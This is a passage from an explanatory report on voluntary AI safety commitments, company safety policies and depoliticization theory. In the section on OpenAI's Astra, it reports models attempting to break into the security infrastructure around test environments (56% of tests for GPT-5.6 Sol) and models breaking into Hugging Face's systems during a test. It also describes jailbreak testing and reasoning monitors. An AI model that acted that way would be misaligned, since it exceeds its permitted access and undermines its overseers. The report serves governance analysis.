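# Voluntary AI safety commitments and the shift of public decisions from government to companies

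## What AI developers promised, and to whom

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises that companies building artificial intelligence (AI) make without being required to by law. The companies promise to test their systems for dangerous abilities, to guard them against theft and misuse and, in some cases, to hold them back. Most of the promises come from frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments arranged and announced some of the promises. Companies wrote others on their own, in documents with names such as "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework". Such a document is generally called a safety policy. It sets out which model capabilities the developer treats as dangerous, how the developer tests for them and what it will do if it finds them.

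Developers began making voluntary safety commitments in 2023, when neither the United States nor the European Union had a law in force on the most capable AI models. Observers have since disagreed about how the commitments affected public decision-making. Some see depoliticization, meaning that fewer matters are open to collective choice and public argument, because private firms now settle questions that belong to the public. Others see temporary measures that served until legislators could act and helped them write the law. Still others think private rule-making suits this technology better than legislation does, with or without supervision by a public authority. Much of the disagreement is about five decisions: how much risk is acceptable, how developers test for it, who judges the result, who can stop a model, and who can change the rules.

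### The White House commitments of 2023

On July 21, 2023, President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He and Vice President Harris had already met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May. Eight promises make up the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the fact sheet that the administration issued that day. The companies undertook to:

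1. test their AI systems before release, partly through independent experts, for risks in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity and for wider effects on society;
2. share information about managing risks with one another and with governments, civil society and academics;
3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against hackers and disloyal staff;
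4. help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems;
5. develop technical means, such as watermarks, of letting users know when content comes from an AI;
6. report publicly what their systems can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, among them bias, discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build and deploy advanced AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

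Some of these commitments are easy to check, such as publishing reports on a model's limitations. Others leave nearly everything open. The fact sheet does not define an independent expert or set a minimum amount of testing or a date for watermarking, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove that a company had failed to "prioritize" a field of research. The companies also agreed to release model weights only when they intend to and have considered the security risks. A company could meet that condition and still give the weights to anyone who wants them.

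The widest gap in the commitments is that the companies promised to test models before release but made no promise about what they would do if the results were bad. A developer could find a serious danger in testing, release the model anyway, and still have kept the testing promise as worded. The White House did not ask companies to say how much danger would be too much. It also set no penalty for breaking a promise and no procedure for detecting a breach.

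The administration presented the commitments as a first step. It said it was developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation, and it had consulted 20 other governments about the commitments. When eight more companies signed up in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability), the White House called the promises an "important bridge to government action". The promises stayed the same, but the signatories were now more varied. Nvidia's main business is chips, Palantir and Salesforce sell software to large organizations, and Scale AI prepares data on which others train their models, so a promise to guard the weights of a frontier model meant less from them than from OpenAI or Google. Apple joined in July 2024 as the sixteenth company.

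### How a safety policy works

Developers' safety policies addressed what to do after a bad test result. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to September 19, 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, that version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would need. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit.

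All three companies have since revised their policies, but the basic mechanism is still recognizable: a capability threshold, a test, a safeguard and, if the safeguard is missing, a halt. OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks are a good example because one of its models, Astra, went through the whole sequence in 2026.

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. An area qualifies only if OpenAI can measure the capability and trace a plausible path from it to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new compared with what tools allowed around 2021,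 and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI deals with smaller harms by other means. By choosing what the framework covers, the company partly decides which risks are acceptable before any test takes place.

Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity (flaws the software's makers do not yet know about) in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when a person gives it only a general goal.

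OpenAI tested Astra in early August 2026, before its release. On August 7 the company announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. Its earlier models had all been rated High or below. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further evidence from the next few weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working attacks on known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of the protective sandbox of a hardened browser, and on a hardened operating system it went from an ordinary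 user's rights to full control.

On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. No single score could have settled the question, because the definition includes words such as "many" and "hardened", and someone has to judge how many systems count as "many". OpenAI made that judgment itself, against its commercial interest in a quick release.

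OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, since such a model could do damage from inside the company even if no customer ever used it. For Astra, the company planned against both people using the model to attack others and the model itself taking unauthorized action.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests. On the company's set of jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model past its limits, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters have to catch what gets through. To check for unauthorized action, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and left them a way to break into the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual production safeguards,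 tried to break in during 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also runs software that monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task partway. Monitoring of this general kind adds about 20% to the computing bill in training, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first. Most of these figures come from OpenAI's own tests, although it also used outside testers to look for weaknesses.

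The last step is to halt development. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard when it published the framework, so the length of any halt depended on a document the company would draft for itself once the need arose.

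On August 7 OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that lacked the required controls. It also paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. The threshold was not the only reason for that pause. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, cites both the evidence about Astra and an incident in which OpenAI's models, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved in the break-in, and OpenAI's September 1 account ties the two-week pause to that incident. The company held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest of them on August 28. By September 1, 25 days after its first warning, it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

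Whether that satisfied a rule to "halt further development" depends on when OpenAI regarded the new standard as specified, and OpenAI interprets its own rule. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that the company's leadership then makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI said in August that government agencies and safety organizations would help test Astra, but under the framework they could only supply evidence, not block the release. OpenAI can also change the rules itself. On August 18 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, though two weeks later it still judged Astra by the existing definition of Critical.

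Anthropic distributes the same powers a little differently. For each capability threshold, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. For instance, if a model could help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon, the company promises to keep up its existing filters, access controls and security. The more general recommendation for the industry is that a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its model.

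Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether a model goes ahead. If the argument for going ahead rests largely on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the danger other developers already create, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold some power over the company without a financial stake in it. The board must also approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust. Outside reviewers must examine the risk report if it covers sufficiently powerful models and the public version leaves out important information. They may publish their disagreement but have no veto. Anthropic writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided which arguments for safety were adequate.

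### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Anthropic's first policy and OpenAI's policy each applied only to the company that wrote it. At the AI Seoul Summit, on May 21, 2024, the governments of Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to adopt policies of this kind. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) contains the full text. Nine of the signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. By February 2025, the UK government had added four more signatories to its list, bringing the total to 20.

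Each company promised to publish a safety policy on severe risks in time for the next summit, in France. The policy would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company could adequately reduce it. It would also explain how the company had arrived at the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and describe both the company's safeguards and the procedure it would follow if a model reached a threshold. In the strongest clause, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard is enough. The White House fact sheet of the year before contains no promise nearly as strong.

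How much the clause demands depends on where the threshold is set, and the two governments left that to each company. A company should define its thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". The home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, so Zhipu.ai would consult the Chinese government and Mistral the French. Another country whose citizens use the model, or would suffer from its misuse, has no part in setting the threshold unless the company chooses to count it among the trusted actors. A home government could object that a threshold is too lax, but the commitments give it no power to tighten the threshold. The only firm outside constraint is that thresholds should be in line with relevant international agreements to which the home government is a party.

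The companies also judge their own results. They may continue with a model only if they assess that the remaining risk stays below the threshold, though they should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". They promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except for details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should share such details with trusted actors, including their home governments, again "as appropriate". Each company should explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing its models and its policy, so a company could comply by reporting that none of them does. The signatories may change their approach as the science develops if they publish the change and their reasons. As in Washington, the governments attached no penalty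 for breaking the commitments.

At the close of the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These would include a common view of when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without suitable safeguards. Public thresholds of this kind would give outsiders a standard for judging companies' private ones, but the commitments that the companies signed did not depend on them.

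### The Dumfries House Principles of 2026

The newest example dates from December 4, 2026. It began in September, when King Charles III invited AI leaders, including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then worked out a text with the participants in confidential talks. It announced the outcome in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The King gave a reception at Buckingham Palace for the contributors, who included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as from government, universities and charities.

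King Charles's AI summit produced ten principles. AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and humans must always remain in control of it, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press report that quotes from the text. Constantin summarizes several others in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026): AI must serve people and the environment, caution at the frontier is common sense, power over the technology should be accountable, and society should share the benefits and burdens fairly. The principles also cover fulfilling work and wider access to education.

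The Ditchley Foundation writes that its aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to offer human values and limits against which people can judge their choices. These values are less precise than the Seoul text. A reader can check whether a company published a safety policy by the date it had promised, but whether it has been prudent at the frontier is a matter of opinion.

It is not clear who has promised what. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse follows the BBC in referring to "signatories", and lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among them. Ditchley names contributors and participants, but its announcement does not mention signatures. LaCasse adds that it is unclear how binding the principles are. By contrast, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which American developers agreed with the White House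 in September 2026, has deadlines. The King said at the palace that the talks had involved "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". Because the talks were confidential, the public did not learn what arguments had shaped the principles.

People call all these promises voluntary because no law required companies to make them or penalized those that refused. That includes the promises that a president, two governments or a king did much to bring about.

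## What depoliticization means, and which kind a company promise could be

The political scientists Matthew Flinders and Matt Wood define depoliticization as "the narrowing of the boundaries of democratic politics", as quoted in Policy & Politics' *April 2014 Special Issue* (2014). Most of the early research was about British economic policy, especially ministers giving up direct control of it. The concept needs some adjustment to fit companies that build AI, because nobody handed them their power the way a finance minister hands control of interest rates to a central bank.

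### Hay's model

Much of this research builds on a model by the political scientist Colin Hay. In *Why We Hate Politics* (2007), Hay begins with why societies need politics, using pollution as an example. A company that pays to protect the environment is at a disadvantage if its rivals do not, so it cannot afford to pay unless it is confident that they will too. If nobody has authority over them, the companies keep doing damage that harms everyone. A public regulator can solve this problem by setting standards that bind them all. Anthropic faces a similar problem when it declines to follow its industry-wide recommendations alone.

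Hay defines politics as "the capacity for agency and deliberation in situations of genuine collective or social choice" (quoted in Leighton's book review, *Why We Hate politics by Colin Hay*). On this definition an earthquake is not political, because nobody can decide to prevent it. What someone eats for breakfast is not political either, because it concerns only that person. Almost anything else can be political, whether or not a government is involved.

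Hay sorts issues into four categories. In the realm of necessity, outcomes are left to fate or nature. In the private sphere, people make their own individual choices. In the public sphere, they debate issues or deal with them together outside the government itself; Hay puts independent central banks here. In the governmental sphere, ministers and legislators take issues up. An issue becomes more political with each step from necessity toward government and less political with each step back. One of Hay's examples, according to Toplišek's *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism*, is the smacking of children, which enters the governmental sphere when governments take up what they once left to parents.

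*Exploring the role of the state in the depoliticisation of UK transport* (Reardon and Marsden, 2020) uses more than 150 documents covering 30 years to trace how road traffic in Britain became a political question and then stopped being one. In 1989 the Department of Transport forecast that vehicle miles would increase by 142% by 2025. Ministers treated the amount of traffic as belonging to the realm of necessity. They asked how to make room for it, not whether there had to be so much, and committed £6 billion to new motorways and trunk roads.

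Academic research then made the forecast seem less inevitable. It found that new roads encouraged people to make trips they would not otherwise have made, so the volume of traffic depended partly on drivers' choices. That put the issue at least in the private sphere. Protesters took it into the public sphere by organizing across the country against road projects, which they said harmed protected landscapes and local communities. The government responded by opening what it called a "great debate", and by 1996 it accepted that it needed measures to reduce traffic growth. The issue had reached the governmental sphere by March 1997, when Parliament passed a law requiring local authorities to draw up traffic reduction plans and set targets.

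The issue did not stay there long. Both Conservative and Labour ministers refused to set a national target. The Labour government elected in 1997 accepted a second traffic law only on condition that the minister could decline to set one. It then declined, citing the advice of the Commission for Integrated Transport, an arm's-length body it had set up. The government also gave local councils the power to charge drivers for using roads and left them to defend the charges to voters, which moved the issue out of central government. The Department of Transport had already said that people could responsibly choose for themselves between car, bus and train, which made traffic a private matter. Official documents also went back to treating growth in traffic as inevitable and as a condition of economic growth. The department's own statistics did not support this. Car travel per person had fallen by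 about 10% since the mid-1990s, and total traffic held up largely because the population was growing and aging. By the 2010s the government was again spending heavily on roads.

Real events did not follow the model's order exactly. The department's appeal to private choice, for example, dates from 1996, a year before traffic reached the statute book. Toplišek's deeper objection is that Hay's straight line up and down leaves out ideology and power, so it cannot explain why issues move. Still, the model is useful for describing where an issue stands, as long as one specifies which part of the issue is meant. British drivers blockaded oil refineries over fuel tax in 2000, and more than 1.8 million people signed a petition against national road charges in 2007, but hardly anyone campaigned about the traffic forecasts. Reardon and Marsden conclude that solutions return to public argument more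 easily than the definition of the problem does, because people notice solutions. A capability threshold in a safety policy is more like the forecasts than the fuel tax, because it determines what counts as a problem and few people outside the field will read it.

### Three forms of depoliticization

Flinders and Wood thought earlier researchers had paid too much attention to ministers. Their 2014 article *Rethinking depoliticisation*, which opened the new debate, looked beyond government and named each of Hay's three downward steps. Wood explains all three in a short summary of the argument, also titled *Rethinking Depoliticisation*.

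Governmental depoliticization happens when politicians give decisions to people outside the central state, such as experts or independent agencies. They can do this by creating a new body, adopting rules that limit their own choices, or spreading responsibility over so many participants that nobody can say who is to blame. In 2003 Lord Falconer, a British cabinet minister, said that the government wanted to place power "not with politicians but with those best fitted in different ways to deploy it". Hay (2007), in *Why Westminster must put its house in order*, called this an "extraordinary admission". Hay argued that an election no longer connects voters to decisions if they only choose people who will assign those decisions to others.

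Societal depoliticization is the movement of an issue from the public to the private sphere. It can happen without any decision by a minister, when journalists, campaigners, celebrities and politicians talk about the issue less and it drops out of public debate.

In discursive depoliticization, people move an issue into the realm of necessity by describing it as fate or as something to which there is no alternative. This can happen even while they argue loudly about the issue. In Wood's example, if everyone debates immigration but the only policy anyone discusses is limiting it as far as possible, the question of what to do is no longer political.

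### Where a company promise fits

Wood describes societal depoliticization as a privatization of issues "not formally, but in terms of their salience as topics in public debate". By this definition, a company's promise to govern itself does not automatically count, even though it leaves a public concern with a private firm. If a company alone decides how dangerous a model may be, but newspapers and legislators argue about its decision every day, the issue is still fully public. Societal depoliticization can also happen without a company deciding anything, as when a government agency sets the limit and nobody outside the agency pays attention.

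Critics of voluntary commitments usually object that companies are making decisions that public bodies made or could have made. Wood describes a different change, in which people debate an issue less in public, whoever formally decides it. The two often occur together, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The public can argue loudly about AI while OpenAI sets its own thresholds, so defenders of voluntary commitments can't cite that argument as evidence that the public decides anything.

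Hay's original account of depoliticization does include the transfer of decisions. His cases, as Leighton reports them, include the "replacement of formal governance outright with that by the market" in the British privatizations of the 1980s. That change was entirely formal. The state sold its assets, along with the right to decide how to run them. Hay also counts cases where governments leave the environment to consumers, who are supposed to protect it through what they buy. Flinders and Wood kept part of this in their 2014 article, which includes a shift toward individual responses to collective problems in its definition of societal depoliticization. The definition therefore combines who acts with how much people talk, while Wood's summary focuses on how much they talk.

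A transfer can also be described as depoliticization, which Flinders and Buller (2006) call "arena-shifting" in *Depoliticisation* because politics continues in a different place. Wamsley (2025) explains in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* that the new place is usually further from elections and public debate. In the passages that Reardon and Marsden quote, Flinders and Buller describe politicians who begin to govern indirectly, or who try to persuade the public that it can no longer reasonably hold them responsible for a decision.

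This comes closest to what happens with a company promise. When OpenAI's leadership decided in September 2026 that Astra's safeguards were adequate, it settled a political question inside a company. But Flinders and Buller describe politicians who shift the arena themselves, by setting up an agency or adopting a rule, and who can in principle take the decision back. No government created OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, appointed its members or wrote its instructions. The rules in a safety policy bind the company rather than politicians, and the company can change them.

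All these theories describe movement, so they need a starting point. British ministers set interest rates before the Bank of England did, but no minister anywhere approved the release of frontier models before 2023. Companies released them when they saw fit and did not have to say what level of danger they would have found unacceptable. Compared with that starting point, the White House and Seoul commitments would count as politicization by Hay's definition, because they asked companies to publish things that only insiders had known, and heads of government discussed the results.

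The answer is the opposite if the commitments are compared with what government might have done instead. Suppose that legislators in 2023 had been ready to pass a law with public thresholds and a regulator able to stop a release, and that the promises persuaded them to wait. Then the commitments left companies with decisions that would otherwise have become public. Much of the quarrel over voluntary commitments is about which comparison is fair. The evidence for this second comparison is bound to be weaker, because it requires judging what a government could and would have done, while the first requires only knowing what companies did before.

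The answer can also differ across the five decisions. Under the Seoul commitments, for example, a company still decides how much risk is acceptable but promises to explain its choice publicly, which opens that choice to more debate.

Discursive depoliticization could also occur, though less obviously, if ministers adopted a company's view of its competitors. A developer may argue, as Anthropic's policy allows, that its model adds little to the danger from other developers. This can be sound reasoning for a single company, which has to take its competitors' conduct as given because it cannot control them. A legislature does not have to, because it can bind all the developers under its jurisdiction at once. If ministers speak of the race between developers as something that simply happens, they treat as fate what Hay would call a collective action problem, which is the kind of problem politics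 exists to solve.

### Government at one remove

Peter Burnham, whose 2001 article on Britain's Labour government did much to start the study of depoliticization, argues that a government can hand over a decision and still control it. He defines depoliticization as "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making" and regards it as a way of governing. The decision stays political, but ministers no longer look responsible for it. This report has so far relied on the opposite assumption, that a government loses control of the decisions it hands over.

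Diamond's *New Labour and the politics of depoliticisation* (2013) explains how this worked under Tony Blair. The government replaced discretion in economic policy with rules, which reassured the financial markets and let ministers pass on the blame for unpopular results. In public services it gave the job of delivery to bodies outside the central state, while the prime minister's office, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury strengthened their hold on policy and decided what those bodies should achieve. Burnham's later chapter *Depoliticisation* (2015) says that state managers can "paradoxically enhance political control" in this way. Britain's fiscal rules, which limit borrowing and spending, bind governments only loosely. Wamsley notes that governments set these rules for themselves and often break or adjust them, yet still invoke fiscal discipline to justify what they do.

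On Burnham's view, the White House may have gained power from the voluntary commitments. It had no statute to enforce, yet it obtained promises from seven leading companies. The administration could take some of the credit if the promises worked, while a failure would mean the companies had broken their word. But a government that steers indirectly needs a means of control, such as the definition of price stability that the British Treasury gives the Bank of England to work toward. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul text gave any government a comparable way to correct a company's threshold. Governments were left with informal pressure, chiefly the possibility of a law, which works only as long as companies believe a law might come.

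Diamond reports another objection to Burnham, from several scholars who argue that ministers often want to look in command, particularly after a terrorist attack or a natural disaster, when people expect them to act. The July 2023 ceremony fits this better than it fits blame avoidance. The president brought the companies to the White House and announced their promises himself, so he was not trying to hide the government's part.

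Foster, Kerr and Byrne, in *Rolling back to roll forward* (2014), go further than Burnham. They draw on the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of governmentality, roughly the study of how authorities rule by shaping the way people and organizations conduct themselves. They argue that depoliticization can mask a "rolling forward" of the state while it appears to retreat. It also makes neoliberalism, the belief that markets should organize as much of social life as possible, seem a legitimate basis for government. In Toplišek's example, a government influenced by this belief no longer aims directly at full employment but presses individuals to be more flexible, enterprising and competitive, and so becomes involved in how they live.

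Something similar could be true of AI companies. The Seoul commitments covered how companies assess danger and make decisions, internal matters that no law had reached. The commitments extended public authority if companies changed how they worked because governments had asked them to. But if companies only wrote down what they already intended to do, the state gained little beyond taking part in the announcement.

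In their traffic study, Reardon and Marsden found central government behind every form of depoliticization in the case, including the forms that supposedly take place in society at large. This supports the general suspicion that the state is seldom absent. Fawcett and Marsh, in *Depoliticisation, governance and political participation*, call the state's role "metagovernance", which means overseeing the arrangements by which others govern.

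These objections weaken the claim that companies have taken over public decisions, because a government may still be influencing the outcome. They have little force against the complaint about lost public debate. When a minister quietly persuades a company to lower a threshold, the public keeps some control over the decision through the minister, but voters can hardly debate pressure they cannot see.

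### When everything counts as depoliticization

A concept that covers delegation, silence, fatalistic language and hidden government risks covering everything. Burnham complains that the broader uses end in the "rather bland assertion that 'depoliticisation is everywhere'". Even the scholars who broadened the concept admitted that interest in the subject "has not been matched by conceptual precision", a remark that Fawcett and Marsh quote and agree with. Hay was not persuaded that the field needed a new start. In *Depoliticisation as process, governance as practice*, a reply to the 2014 collection, Hay argued that the earlier theory could already account for issues that lose and regain their political character, and that the new case studies relied on it.

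Suppose a legislature passes a law on frontier AI models and creates an expert agency to enforce it. The agency is at arm's length from ministers, and the law limits what ministers may do. By Flinders and Wood's definition, this is governmental depoliticization. If a voluntary promise and the law that replaces it both depoliticize AI, we cannot use the term to tell which leaves the public with more say. But legislators can amend the law and abolish the agency, while they cannot amend a company's safety policy.

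Two narrower questions are more useful. One is whether choices moved to companies. Answering it requires checking, for each of the five decisions, who had the final word, whether a public body could overrule the company, and whether the promise changed either of these. A choice that no public body had made or could have made does not count as a transfer, however important it is. A claim that a promise took the place of a law should be supported by some sign that the law was a real possibility, such as a bill with support or an existing power that officials chose not to use.

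The other question is whether public argument shrank. Bills, hearings, election campaigns, news coverage and opinion polls give some indication. But the amount of argument is not enough to go on, because people can argue a great deal about a single option, as Wood's immigration example shows. It also matters whether the promises caused any change. Public attention shifts for many reasons, so a quiet year after a summit does not prove that the summit calmed people down.

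The answers need not agree. Wood points to fertility treatment and prostitution, which a government may handle at arm's length while the public debates them intensely. Flinders and Wood, in *When Democracy Fails*, suggest that delegation and public scrutiny can reinforce each other. Politicians who feel under constant scrutiny distance themselves from the public, and the public then tries harder to close the gap.

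Berlin's water supply shows how the answers can change over time. As Beveridge and Naumann describe in *Global norms, local contestation*, the city sold part of its water company in 1999, during a fiscal crisis. Two utilities, RWE of Germany and Véolia of France, came to hold 24.9% each. The city government presented the sale as a necessity, and decisions moved toward private firms with little public opposition. Over the following years the sale became a focus of opposition to market-oriented policy in the city, but the private owners kept their shares. In 2011 campaigners won a referendum that, according to Muehlebach (2019), in *Toward a Social Infrastructure*, forced the city to take the utility back. Three of the four main parties had by then put the idea in their manifestos, and in May 2012 RWE agreed to sell its share to the city. Berlin still had large debts, so the circumstances that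 had supposedly made the sale necessary had not gone away.

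## The view that public decisions passed to companies

Critics of voluntary AI commitments believe that public decisions have passed into private hands. The case differs from Berlin's, where residents could identify the utility their city had sold and force the city to buy it back, because no government ever owned a frontier model. Carvao (2025) writes that "decision-making shifts from public to private hands". In Carvao's account, technology companies once worked mostly within laws that elected officials had written, whereas AI companies now set the agenda and draft their own guidelines.

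Hardly any of these critics use the word depoliticization. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, use the verb once, in explaining why activists distrust consultations that serve to "depoliticise opposition". The others write about accountability, democratic oversight or self-regulation. Most of these critics mean that decisions have passed to companies. They say less about a loss of public debate, which would be hard to claim while people are arguing loudly about AI in public.

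### The complaint in its holders' words

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has argued more persistently than anyone that public decisions about AI have passed to companies. In *The empty national AI policy framework* (Brookings, 2026), he and the former antitrust official Bill Baer write that the public worries too much about machines escaping human control, when the more immediate danger is that decisions about AI rest with "a handful of individuals responsible primarily to themselves and their shareholders". They want Congress to set up an expert federal agency, as it did for earlier technologies, so that the companies no longer write their own rules.

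At the G7 meeting in 2026, the heads of AI companies sat beside the leaders of the largest democracies and proposed a common framework under which companies and governments would share some of the oversight. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Wheeler recommended accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society joined companies in setting the standards and someone could enforce them. Wheeler was more critical of the accord that American developers reached with the Trump administration that September, objecting in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that it leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal supervision.

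Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and saw him return within days. Drawing on that experience in The Economist in May 2024, they concluded that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Their argument does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. OpenAI had given its board the power to put the company's mission ahead of investors' returns, and they judged that even this arrangement had failed.

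Cohen and Suzor, of Queensland University of Technology, make the most careful version of this complaint. Companies and governments all say that AI should serve the public interest, but people disagree about what that requires. The important questions are therefore who settles the disagreement and how anyone can challenge the answer. Cohen and Suzor call an arrangement contestable if outsiders can challenge its decisions and it responds when they do. They say this requires that people outside the company can organize, that power is divided so that the same people do not control everything, and that there is information the company does not control.

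A company can listen to the public and still fail this test. Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, and Meta has tried citizens' assemblies. Cohen and Suzor point out that in such exercises the company chooses the questions and the participants, and keeps the right to judge whether a recommendation is feasible. It can leave out the questions that would disrupt its business most. For example, it might let a panel help decide how a chatbot talks about religion but not ask whether the company should train a more powerful model at all.

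### Who holds the five decisions

The Seoul commitments and the safety policies are specific enough for a reader to check the complaint against them, one decision at a time.

| Decision | Seoul commitments | OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable | Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" | Each company defines its own thresholds |
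| How developers test for it | The company chooses, and considers outside evaluations "as appropriate" | The company chooses the tests, and outside testers contribute |
| Who judges the result | The company | At OpenAI, the leadership, with oversight from a board committee; at Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
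| Who can stop a model | The company, which promises to stop if no safeguard is enough | The same company leaders; outside reviewers have no veto |
| Who can change the rules | The company, if it publishes the change and its reasons | OpenAI itself; at Anthropic, the board after consulting the trust |

Companies make the final decision in every row of the table. Outsiders can advise, test and criticize, and in some cases the company has promised to let them. The table supports the critics best on the first, third and fifth decisions. Together, these let a company set the limit, judge whether it has stayed within it and then change it, with only the outside checks it has agreed to, which is the opposite of Cohen and Suzor's divided power.

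A small example shows the three powers together. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The deadline was January 1, 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system, compared its findings with those of bounties it had run on its biological weapons safeguards, and judged that it had completed the goal on October 6. It removed the goal from its list on October 19. There is no reason to doubt that the system works, but Anthropic wrote the goal, chose the comparison and judged the result without needing anyone else's agreement.

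"The company" can also be a small group. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, gives 50.1% of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters to an entity whose only initial members are the seven co-founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, however, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The arrangement may well restrain the profit motive that worried Toner and McCauley, but it does not make the company answerable to the people its models could harm, who have no vote in any of these bodies.

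The fourth decision is less settled than the table suggests. Nothing in the Seoul text lets a government halt a model, but a legislature could still create that power. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) describe political and industry leaders who have shifted between promoting AI, leaving oversight entirely to industry, and requiring strict official approval before a powerful system goes into wide use. Companies now make the final decision on their own releases only because legislators have left it to them, and an approval requirement would take that decision away.

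### Why acceptable risk is a value judgment

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject a common argument for leaving the first decision to the companies, which is that their engineers know the most about the danger. They say this confuses two different jobs. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and write mainly about military uses of AI, but their argument about risk is general.

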